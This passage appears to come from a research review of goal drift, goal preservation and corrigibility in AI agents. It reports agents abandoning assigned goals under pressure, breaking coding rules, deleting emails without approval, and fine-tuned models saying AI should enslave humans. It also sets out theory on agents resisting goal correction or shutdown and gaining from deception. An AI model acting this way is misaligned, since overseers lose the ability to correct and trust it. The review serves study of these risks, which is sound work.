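The savings depend on what users change. Qi and colleagues examined 30 cases from real coding sessions in which a user sent a message while the agent was still working. Twenty were genuine revisions, and only six of these seemed to leave a separate branch of work untouched. In ten others, the agent would mostly have had to redo everything after a certain point, so a detailed record would have saved little. The sample was too small and selective to show how common each type is.

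Other designs separate the goal from the work more completely. In *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs* (2026), each step declares in advance which earlier results it may use and stores its own result separately instead of adding it to one long transcript. *GitHarness* (2026) keeps the current requirements apart from the work done so far. When they change, its agent returns to an earlier version of the work that fits the new requirements and continues from there.

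A record of an action cannot undo its effects on the outside world. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, note that an agent can delete a file it created, but can only send a correction for an email, and may be unable to do anything about a settled payment. If such a payment conflicts with the new request, no planning method can fully satisfy the user. In simulated tasks, their agent returned to just before the first action that conflicted with the revision. It did about as well as an agent that started over, and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps. Designers can make later changes easier by having agents leave irreversible steps until last.

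## Goal change that nobody asked for

Agents also depart from their goals without being told to. Suppose a user asks an agent for a nonstop flight and it books one with two stops. The agent may have come to care more about price than about stops, or it may have taken "nonstop" as a preference rather than a requirement. Or it may have been looking for nonstop flights and clicked the wrong filter. Only the first is a change of goal, but all three lead to the same booking. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation.

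How someone can undo a change depends on where it is stored.

| Where the change is stored | Example | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| running context | a long log of cheap flights with stops | start a new session |
| memory or self-description files | a saved note that this user cares mainly about price | edit or delete the file |
| the model's weights | training that rewarded low prices | retrain the model or restore an earlier version |

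### A trading test with two rival goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimising the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each quarter, the model received a budget and a list of stocks. Polluting companies grew faster than clean ones, so the model had to choose between low emissions and profit.

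The agent also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal. For example, a pension fund complained that low returns were hurting its retirees. None of these messages contained an instruction to change goals.

The drift score compares each run with a baseline run that had no such messages. If an agent put 80% of its budget into clean stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.2. A second score covers inaction, when an agent keeps stocks it should have sold.

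Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini all drifted. Scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the assigned goal was low emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. A few extra sentences telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal nearly eliminated the drift. Much of the drift may therefore have come from how the agents interpreted their instructions, since a manager told simply to maximise profits might assume that the fund also cares about pollution.

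Switching goals partway through was harder for agents, which had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell their polluting stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero for drift in its purchases in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Across the models, drift through inaction was larger than drift through purchases.

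When Arike and colleagues erased the agent's history at the switch but left its portfolio alone, drift no longer grew with the length of the profit phase. This suggests that the drift came from the context. Filler text of the same length generally caused much less drift than the real history, so the content of the context mattered more than its length. But when they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replaced replies.

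They conclude that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their context contains, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. Such an agent resembles the mice that kept pressing a lever after long training, except that clearing its context removes the habit.

Arike and colleagues also asked each agent to state its goal at the end of the run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always stated the assigned goal, while GPT-4o mini usually stated a different or mixed one when it had been under pressure after the switch. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases correctly, then stated that it was now choosing investments only for their returns. It could still repeat the instruction but no longer treated it as binding, so its goal seems to have changed. In another run, GPT-4o stated the assigned goal, listed the heavy polluters it still owned and recommended selling them.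 It seems to have kept the goal, though it had not been acting on it.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, using the strongly worded instructions. It measured drift at each moment, so an agent's drift score could return to zero. Over 30 quarters of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the seven newer model variants barely drifted.

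They then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had them manage the fund for ten more quarters. Many continued to drift. The table shows this result with those of two other tests.

| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | Switching from a temporary goal after 32 quarters | Adopting a reversed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | recovered | low drift | yes |
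| GPT-5-mini | recovered | low drift | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | recovered inconsistently | low drift | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | drifted further | low drift | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | recovered inconsistently | drifted | usually |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | recovered inconsistently | drifted | no |
| Qwen3-235B | drifted further | drifted | no |

In the switching test, the newer models consistently recognised when the temporary goal had ended, but some failed to act fully on the permanent one. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after such a switch, many put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered after the longer version of this test. Menon and colleagues count keeping the wrong stocks as drift because the instructions required agents to use the whole budget. An agent that has the right goal but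 carries it out badly could also behave this way.

The prompt's wording was part of the problem. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the prompt explicitly included existing holdings in the budget. With a vaguer prompt, it could have read "use your budget" as applying only to new money. The other models improved little or not at all with the clearer wording, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the drift.

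The reversal test used each model's own history. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues rewrote its system prompt to demand low emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. They may have missed the edit or given more weight to their long record of pursuing profit. Either way, they failed to update to the new goal rather than drifting away from it.

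Whether models inherited drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had instructions to treat insured patients first, but messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. When other models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The task required little more than sorting a queue, which may have made the drift easier to correct.

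These tests used five or ten runs per condition, and their newest models date from late 2025, so the results give little indication of how often models from late 2026 would inherit drift.

### Rules that coding agents give up

Arike and colleagues had noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm, which developers train models to value. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents give up a rule more easily when it conflicts with these values. They ran GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 through a series of 12 programming tasks, ten times per condition. A file of standing instructions contained one rule, and comments in the code contained arguments against it.

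| Rule | Comments argued for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| export user records without anonymising them | privacy | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 often broke the rule |
| write passwords into the code for testing | security | GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke it increasingly often |
| skip repeated security checks to save time | security | GPT-5 mini broke it in every run by the ninth task, the others rarely |

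When Saebo and colleagues reversed the rules to protect privacy or security, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke them. But under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes exported personal data in violation of a privacy rule and told the user it was doing this to preserve the data.

A program detected the violations, and a language model judged which of them the agent had explicitly planned. Both methods flagged GPT-5 mini's skipped security checks, so the agent skipped them deliberately. In runs without persuasive comments, the program detected many violations of the password rule that the language model did not judge to be planned. Saebo and colleagues suggest that in these cases the agent failed to follow the rule rather than deciding to break it.

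Even a planned violation doesn't establish that the agent's goal changed. The strongest comments looked like official notices, and one was an announcement that all user data had to be anonymised immediately. An agent that complied may have taken this as a newer instruction from the same company. Its mistake would then be about who is allowed to change the rule. A household robot would make the same mistake if it obeyed a note on the fridge without checking who wrote it.

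### Instructions that go missing

In the tests above, the assigned goal or rule stayed in the system prompt. In longer sessions, the software that runs an agent often replaces older parts of the context with a summary, which can leave out the user's rules. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the effect on seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A typical rule prohibited emails to anyone outside the company, and the agent later received a request to send such an email.

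No model broke the rule when it was fully visible. After a summary, the average violation rate was 30%, and two models reached 59%. In a check on five of the models, violations occurred in 38% of cases where the summary omitted the rule and in none where the summary kept it.

Chen also edited the summaries directly. When the summary left out the rule, the model GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to zero. These agents had lost an instruction, but their goals may not have changed. An agent that had stopped caring about the rule would probably need more than a reminder to follow it.

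The location of a rule also matters. In Chen's tests, summarising caused no extra violations when the rule was in a protected system message, but raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) similarly found that coding agents followed rules in a project's policy file more reliably over many turns than rules in user messages.

An agent's own account of breaking a rule may not reveal that it had lost access to the rule. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest emails to delete but to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without approval. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), the instruction seems to have been lost when the software condensed her large inbox. When Yue asked whether it remembered the rule, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and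 I violated it". But her question had just restated the rule, so the answer doesn't show that the agent had access to it while deleting emails.

Sometimes an agent is never told the limits it is supposed to follow. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a financial firm with 415 contacts, 14 of whom were eligible to receive a certain email. A manager repeatedly pressed the agent, which ran on deepseek-chat, to reach more people. The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the system prompt stated who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when the prompt said only that the agent helped with client communications. In those 13 runs, the agent broke the firm's rules and the law, but it did not depart from any limit it had been given.

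Voroshilov also recorded the agent's searches. Even with the eligibility rules in its prompt, the agent searched for ineligible contacts in all 15 runs, though in most it then rejected them. Counting only emails would miss these searches, but counting every such search as drift would include runs in which the agent went on to follow the rules.

### Changes that memory carries forward

Starting a new session clears the context, but many agents save notes for later sessions. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* (Hall and Nguyen, 2026) quotes a note that Gemini 3 Pro addressed to a future worker. In it, Gemini warns of arbitrary rules and recommends looking for ways to raise complaints, but advises the worker to carry out the task if there are none. A note like this could pass on a grievance without changing the goal of the next session.

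Some agents also have a file describing their character, which the software loads into every session. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether undoing an edit to this file also restores the agent's behaviour. The original file described a careful agent that acknowledges uncertainty, and the edited one described a quick, decisive agent. GPT-4.1 mini answered five ambiguous workplace questions, such as whether to install a security update with incomplete information. Another model scored how decisive each answer was.

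| Self-description | Memory | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| original | none | 2.0 |
| edited | none | 7.0 |
| edited | built up under the edited description | 7.0 |
| original, restored | built up under the edited description | 5.4 |

The edit raised the score by 5 points, and 3.4 of those points (68%) remained after the restoration. The agent's description again called for caution, but its answers were not cautious.

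The saved memories could explain this without any change in the agent's goals. The agent built them up while working with users who repeatedly rewarded speed and confidence. An agent that wants to please its users should learn from this to answer more quickly, however it describes itself. Repeating the run with the same users but without editing the self-description would show how much of the effect came from the edit.

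A second experiment tested GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten questions and measured how far the meaning of each answer moved from the original. When the description was restored but the memory kept, answers were still about 80% as far from the originals as they had been with both the edit and the memory. Tallam acknowledges two confounds. The memory consisted of short technical answers, which may have made the agent's own answers shorter. GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration. Also, no run both restored the description and cleared the memory, so the experiment can't separate a lasting effect of the memory from the effect of any change in context.

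A further problem with the design is that the memory was a fixed list of 50 questions and answers, written in advance and unrelated to the edit. The models retain nothing between calls, so after the restoration they received the original description plus this list, as they would have if nobody had edited the description. The second experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated text changes an agent's answers, but not that the edit's effect lasted.

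External storage can also help keep a goal in place. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, August 2026) describes a game-playing agent whose plan is stored by an ordinary program outside the language model. The agent abandoned its plan in 0% of scorable steps with this store and in 100% without it.

This result comes from one game and three runs per condition, and only two of the three runs without the store produced a score. The agent completed no levels in any of the project's 52 runs, so the experiment doesn't show that following the plan helped. Arjmandi also scored the agent without the store against a plan that the program drew up in the background and never showed to the agent, so its failure to follow that plan doesn't show that it abandoned a goal. The experiment does show that the language model did not reproduce the plan by itself, which is a reason to store commitments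 outside the model.

### Changes in the weights

The coin experiment described at the start comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They used CoinRun, a video game with obstacles to jump over. The agent ran past the moved coin to the right end of the level, but it still avoided the obstacles skilfully. Moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels made this failure much less common.

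The agent had no written instruction to misread, and it could clearly play the game. Its goal did not change when the coin moved, because training had never given it a goal that distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Alternatively, the agent may have had no goal in the fuller sense and only learned to run right. Researchers could test this by building levels where the end lies in another direction and seeing whether the agent heads for it.

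Language models already have broad patterns of behaviour when developers fine-tune them (train them further on a smaller set of examples). In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not disclose them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

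The effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when the same flawed code was presented as material for a security course. Learning to write bad code was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment.

One explanation is that the model already contained a persona, a pattern of behaviour resembling a malicious character, and that the examples strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by finding a few directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to such a persona. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to a model that had never been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

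This doesn't explain why training teaches the model more than how to write flawed code. According to work summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more stable than a change limited to one task. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as unsettled, with rival explanations based on the intent implied by the data and on the training process. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites several methods that can quickly realign an affected model.

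Fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour, and a new session won't undo the change because it is in the weights. It is less clear that the model has a new goal. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, but most of its answers were acceptable. A model with a malicious persona could recommend enslaving humans in one conversation and do nothing towards it in the next. The evidence for a new goal would be stronger if the model worked towards the same harmful outcome over many steps, changed its methods when one failed, and gave up other rewards to achieve it.

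*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. The usual misalignment scores also don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. A model that recommends a dangerous dose because fine-tuning has damaged its medical knowledge could get the same score as one that means to cause harm.

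## Whether an agent would change its own final goal

An agent that can edit its own code, or influence the people who retrain it, has some control over its final goal. The best-known theory predicts that such an agent would usually keep its current goal. This prediction depends on assumptions about how the agent judges the future, and learning agents may not meet them.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

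Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will protect their goals from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity.

Suppose a technician offers to replace the drinks robot's goal with one that rewards clean floors. The robot would serve another 1,000 drinks if it kept its present goal and none if it accepted the new one. If it judges the offer by drinks served, it should refuse. This reasoning depends on five premises.

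1. The agent has a final goal that covers times after the change.
2. It predicts how the change would affect its own later actions.
3. It judges the predicted futures by the goal it has now.
4. With the new goal, it would do less for the present one.
5. The change brings no benefit large enough to make up for this.

Bostrom applies the argument only to final goals, since an agent will routinely replace its subgoals as it learns better methods. Even for final goals, the premises can fail in ordinary ways. For example, a robot whose goal is to serve drinks loses nothing by switching to care about floors once it has served its last drink, and it loses little by switching earlier if an identical copy would serve the same drinks.

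The fifth premise can also fail when refusing to change goals would be worse for the agent's current goals. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a defeated military system that accepts new goals because they preserve some of its old ones, whereas destruction would preserve none. A very poor system might similarly accept payment for adopting the goal of promoting a company's products.

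### Three ways to judge a pill

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) expressed the argument mathematically in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, with each action the agent both does something in the world and chooses the utility function, or scoring rule, that it will have at the next step.

For example, an agent might have two days to gather food and collect one item a day. It scores a berry as 1 and a nut as 0. Before it starts, it can take a free pill that would make it score every item as 10. If it took the pill, it would have no reason to prefer berries, so it would gather at random and collect one berry and one nut on average.

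| Agent | Scores the future by | Foresees its own changed conduct? | Value with pill | Value without pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | its future standard | makes no difference here | 20 | 2 |
| ignorant | its present standard | no | 2 | 2 |
| realistic | its present standard | yes | 1 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent takes the pill because it adds up the scores it will give outcomes when they happen. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can always do as well as possible by switching to a rule that gives everything the top score. In their example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1, whatever happens on the board. The system that made Bob believe conspiracy theories also counted the scores he would give after he had changed.

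The ignorant agent expects to keep gathering berries whether or not it takes the pill, so it is indifferent to taking it. If it happens to take the pill, it ends up with one berry on average instead of two. An agent that treats itself as separate from the world it acts on could easily make this mistake.

Only the realistic agent refuses the pill. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, its behaviour will stay optimal by its original standard, whatever changes it makes to itself. It can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) earlier proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. Under that rule, even the ignorant agent would refuse the pill, but only because it stays as it is when it expects no gain from changing.

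If the designers of a realistic agent meant to reward nuts but wrote "berries" by mistake, the agent will resist the correction, although *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to construct goals that remove the incentive to resist. The agent may also stop itself from exploring, because exploring usually looks worse than not exploring by its current estimates.

Learning what someone wants can cause the same conflict. A realistic robot has a reason to stop learning about its owner's taste if each new fact overwrites its utility function. If its goal is always to serve what the owner likes, and new facts change only its beliefs about the owner, learning them helps it achieve that goal.

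### Whether giving up a goal is a failure

Some philosophers reject the idea that a rational agent must judge a change of goal by its present goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent can abandon a goal without ever failing to take the means required by a goal it has at the time, because once the goal is gone, the agent no longer has a reason to pursue it.

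Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall half finished. On Southan and colleagues' view she was never irrational, because she worked towards her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that Marian made her mistake when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall then and knew she had to keep that goal to get one. Southan and colleagues answer that keeping a goal is an exception to the usual rule about necessary means, because she could fail to keep the goal only after she no longer had it.

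The two sides disagree about what having a goal involves. If wanting a blue wall includes caring about the wall's colour tomorrow, even if one's wants have changed by then, the critic is right. Southan and colleagues assume that having a goal involves less than this, and they don't predict that agents will abandon their goals. For predicting what an agent will do, the agent's own standard matters more than whether philosophers would call it rational. If developers train agents on long tasks and reward only the finished result, agents that lose interest halfway will score badly, so training will tend to favour agents like the critic's Marian.

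Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory and found some support for Bostrom's view. Even if an agent's desires are chosen at random, rational choice is biased towards preserving them. But this is a tendency across many possible desires, so it doesn't settle what an agent with particular desires would do.

### Changes the agent can't foresee

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly how each modification would affect its later behaviour. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro predicted that AI systems would study themselves in detail before making changes, because a subtle mistake could make all their future actions work against their present goals.

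*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a property of a program's behaviour will survive its next self-modification. The proof uses Rice's theorem, a classic result on which questions about programs an algorithm can answer. Some modifications may still be safe, and it may still be possible to check a particular one. An agent could accept only changes that it has proved beneficial, as in the Gödel machine, a self-rewriting design that Everitt and colleagues discuss, but it would then have to reject good changes whenever it couldn't find a proof.

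*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) considers agents that make any change they can prove will immediately increase their utility on the evidence they have. Such a change can destroy the conditions that make learning reliable. For example, the drinks robot might replace its simple model of the household's orders with one flexible enough to match every past order. The new model would fit the records better but might predict tomorrow's orders worse, leaving the robot with the same goal but less able to achieve it.

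An agent that wants to protect its goal could still lose it by accident while modifying itself. That risk gives it a reason not to modify itself, but rivals that accept the risk may improve faster.

### Changing a goal to get a better deal

An agent can sometimes serve its present goal by giving it up, at least in part. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) gives three conditions that most such cases would meet: the agent expects the change to serve its present goal, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goal.

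In one example, an AI system wants help from a woman named Alice. Suppose her help is worth 10 to the system, and giving her the promised reward is a loss of 3. Once Alice has helped, the system does better by keeping the reward. She foresees this and refuses, so the system gets nothing. If it visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5, it will prefer to give her the reward. Alice then helps, and the system gains 7 by its original standard.

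Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to changes inside the agent, and Alice responds to the change itself. Both analyses use the agent's present goal to evaluate the change, but their answers differ because Alice's behaviour depends on what she can see of that goal.

Negotiation can produce the same incentive. For example, two agents might have to agree on how to split $100, or both get nothing. If one visibly changes its goal so that it prefers no deal to receiving less than $80, an ordinary opponent will probably give it $80. But if both agents make this change, they can't agree and both get nothing.

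An agent can also benefit from remaining able to lie. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI system defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is. A system that cannot lie will announce that a strong castle is strong, so the attacker can infer from its silence that a castle is weak. If the defender loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 2 when the fields are raided, a system that cannot lie loses 5 on average, while one with a reputation for lying loses only 2.

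A series of changes can defeat the original goal even when each change looks good at the time. In another of Miller and colleagues' hypothetical examples, a system whose only goal is to make paperclips allies with one whose only goal is to make thumbtacks, and both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to each. They then meet a more powerful system whose goal favors thumbtacks and opposes paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt that goal.

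| Decision | Option | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Score by the goal at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | stay alone | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| first | form the alliance | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| second | fight | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| second | give in | 0 | 100 | 50 |

The paperclip system accepts both changes and ends up with no paperclips, although it would have had 40 by staying alone. It could protect itself by including in its new goal a ban on any later change that is worse by the original standard. But Miller and colleagues point out that allies will trust a new goal less if the agent's past goals have made it easy to change again.

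At one extreme, many systems with the same technology compete for scarce resources, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they cannot coordinate. Miller and colleagues argue that the survivors would give up almost all of their original goals for whichever goals best influenced other agents. At the other extreme, a system far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to bargain. Between these extremes, an agent may be able to use contracts or its reputation instead of changing its goal. An agent that does change its goal also has to prove that the change is real, since its best option would often be to keep its goal and convince others that it had changed.

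Some exceptions don't depend on other agents. Bostrom notes that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It might also delete a part of its goal that takes a lot of storage and will almost certainly never matter.

### Goals that stop making sense

An agent can't use its present goal to judge the future if the goal is defined by things that are no longer in the agent's model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things the model contains. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a model based on quantum physics, atoms may not appear in it. The old goal then gives no score to any state of the new model, so the agent has to translate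 the goal into the new model's terms.

De Blanc tested one method of translation on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. The method searches for a way to convert positions in each model into positions in the other, so that both models predict nearly the same movements and observations.

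In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one. Its second and fourth positions matched the old corridor's second and third, and its middle position was split about evenly between those same two old positions. The right end therefore kept its score of 1, and every other position scored 0, as most people would expect.

The translation is less obvious if the agent had wanted to be in the third of the four positions. With the same matching, its goal would now give these scores.

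| Position in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0 | about 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The old goal didn't imply that the middle of a longer corridor was worth half as much as the position next to it. That value comes from the translation method, and another method could have given a different one. Bostrom treats this kind of change as a new representation of the same goal. That works well for the right end of the corridor, but when several translations fit the old goal equally well, the agent's old preferences don't determine which one it should choose.

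Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors report, since these reports keep their form when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, not the reports, which an agent might learn to manipulate. His own method works only for small models with finitely many states, and he offered it as a starting point.

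### Whether learning produces fixed goals

The argument for goal preservation explains why an agent that already has a final goal would keep it, but critics in a 2022 online debate pointed out that it doesn't explain why learning would produce such a goal. People plan skilfully in many areas of life without any obvious fixed goal governing all of them, and they often welcome changes in what they want. Humans also became far more capable than other apes without their goals becoming more fixed, as far as anyone can tell. An AI system that resembled people in this respect might be open to persuasion about its values.

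*Review of debate on instrumental convergence* adds that a network does not necessarily adopt its reward function as a goal. The agent that ran past the coin is a simple example.

Defenders of the argument reply that unstable goals tend to become stable. Consider a forager that wants berries on odd days and nuts on even days. If it can lock in its current goal on the first of ten days, it should, because by that day's standard it gets ten berries instead of five. If it first gets the chance on the second day, it should lock in nuts. An agent like this doesn't need a stable goal to begin with, because it has a reason to make its goal permanent under either one, and the timing only affects which goal lasts. It could also adopt a compromise between the two goals, which would save the effort of undoing its own work.

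Whether this works depends on what each temporary goal covers. On odd days, the forager in this example wants berries on all ten days, so its preferences reverse overnight, like those of the man Strotz studied. Another forager might always want berries on odd days and nuts on even days, like the household that planned in May to give up caffeine in June. It would behave the same way but have no temporary goal to lock in. Many human changes are like the second forager's. A hungry person, for example, wants food now but does not try to stay hungry.

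A second reply is that competition favours agents with stable goals, because they can complete long projects. Developers do want agents that finish what they start, but this only requires an agent to stay committed to a project until it is done. It can then take up a different one. Such an agent may still want money or computing power, which are useful for almost any project, without caring whether its goals stay the same.

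The main alternative view is that learning produces many dispositions, each active in only some situations. Suppose someone who has learned to be kind and not to steal has to decide which charity to support. Neither disposition helps much, so they adopt the utilitarian idea that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being. Later they realise that this idea could justify stealing to donate, so they decide to apply it only to choices between charities. Their older values limited the new one, but no single goal controlled the process.

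This kind of bargaining could end in a compromise that the agent then protects as a fixed goal. It could also continue indefinitely, since the agent may keep encountering situations that its old values don't cover. An agent with a single fixed goal should resist any change that would make it pursue that goal less, while an agent with many dispositions should resist changes in familiar situations but accept new values where its existing ones give little guidance.

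Evidence from 2025 and 2026 isn't yet enough to decide between these views. Brown and Young's maze agents kept some of their earlier values after retraining, but the experiment gave them no way to protect those values. Context causes drift in language models, which fits the view that their values depend on the situation. Researchers have also found that some trained models act to prevent changes to their goals.

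Such findings don't show how strong or general the resistance is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines the related claim that advanced AI systems will resist shutdown with catastrophic results. It concludes that the empirical case needs much more evidence and the theoretical case needs several more assumptions. One difficulty is that something can help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve all of them together. Staying switched on helps a robot serve drinks, but not obey an owner who tells it to switch off. Keeping its current goal would likewise conflict with obedience if the owner wanted to change that goal.

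*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the similar problem that an agent may value keeping its options open, but not enough to cause a catastrophe. In the pill example, the realistic agent expects to lose one berry by taking the pill, so it would give up at most one berry to avoid it. If it had 1,000 days to gather food instead of two, it would give up as many as 500. How much an agent would give up to keep its goal depends on how far into the future the goal extends and how much the agent's own actions affect whether the goal is achieved.

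## Designing agents that accept new goals

An agent that judges every change by its present goal will usually resist being given a new goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build an agent with no incentive to resist. They call an agent corrigible if it lets its programmers alter it or switch it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and gives any agents it builds these same properties.

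Penalising bad behaviour does not make an agent accept new goals. An agent that loses points for deception still gains from misleading its programmers, so it has a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Paying the agent to accept

Suppose the drinks robot expects to score 10, measured by its present goal, if its owner leaves it alone. If it accepts an update, it expects to score only 4 by that same goal, because the updated robot will serve fewer drinks. It can jam the receiver that picks up updates, but this takes time and reduces its expected score to 9. It will jam the receiver whenever it thinks the chance of an update is above one in six.

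In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed changing the agent's scoring rule so that the agent's expected score is the same whether or not a particular event happens. The new rule subtracts the score the agent expects if the event happens and adds the score it expects otherwise. For the robot, the adjustment is 10 − 4 = 6 points, which offsets what it would lose by accepting.

| Payment for accepting | Value of accepting | What the robot has reason to do |
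|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | jam the receiver |
| 6 | 10 | carry on serving and accept any update |
| 8 | 12 | provoke an update |

Soares and colleagues proved that the reward an agent gets for accepting a change can be too small or too large. An agent that gains from being switched off might do harm on purpose so that its programmers switch it off. The right reward also changes with circumstances. If a robot learns of a party and expects 30 points by staying as it is, a reward of 6 points may no longer be enough.

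The point at which designers calculate the compensating reward also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a version that matches the reward the agent expects once it has reached a place where people can switch it off. Such an agent may still gain by taking a route that avoids that place.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) extended the method to agents that score themselves by the new goal after an update. Suppose the robot's new goal is to serve coffee, and it expects to score 7 points on that goal. It then receives a compensatory reward of 10 − 7 = 3 points. If it had stocked up on coffee beforehand, it would expect to score 9 points and the compensatory reward would fall to 1. The total is 10 either way, so the robot gains nothing by preparing for the new goal.

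The robot therefore pursues its old goal fully until the update and its new goal fully afterwards. In the two-day purchase, it would buy the tea pack even if it knew its owner would want coffee on the second day. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires such an agent to give up anything it will later value in exchange for a tiny gain now.

### No reason to keep the channel working

The Arbital article *Utility indifference* lists three aims for an agent with a switch that changes its goal. The agent should not want to prevent people from using the switch, should not want to cause them to use it, and should want to keep it working. Making the agent indifferent to whether the switch is used does not achieve the third aim.

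Suppose the drinks robot is writing software for a second robot. Software that obeys updates takes slightly longer to write, but if an update arrives and the second robot ignores it, the result is a disaster by the updated standard.

| Software | Score with no update | Score after an update | Payment | Total after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
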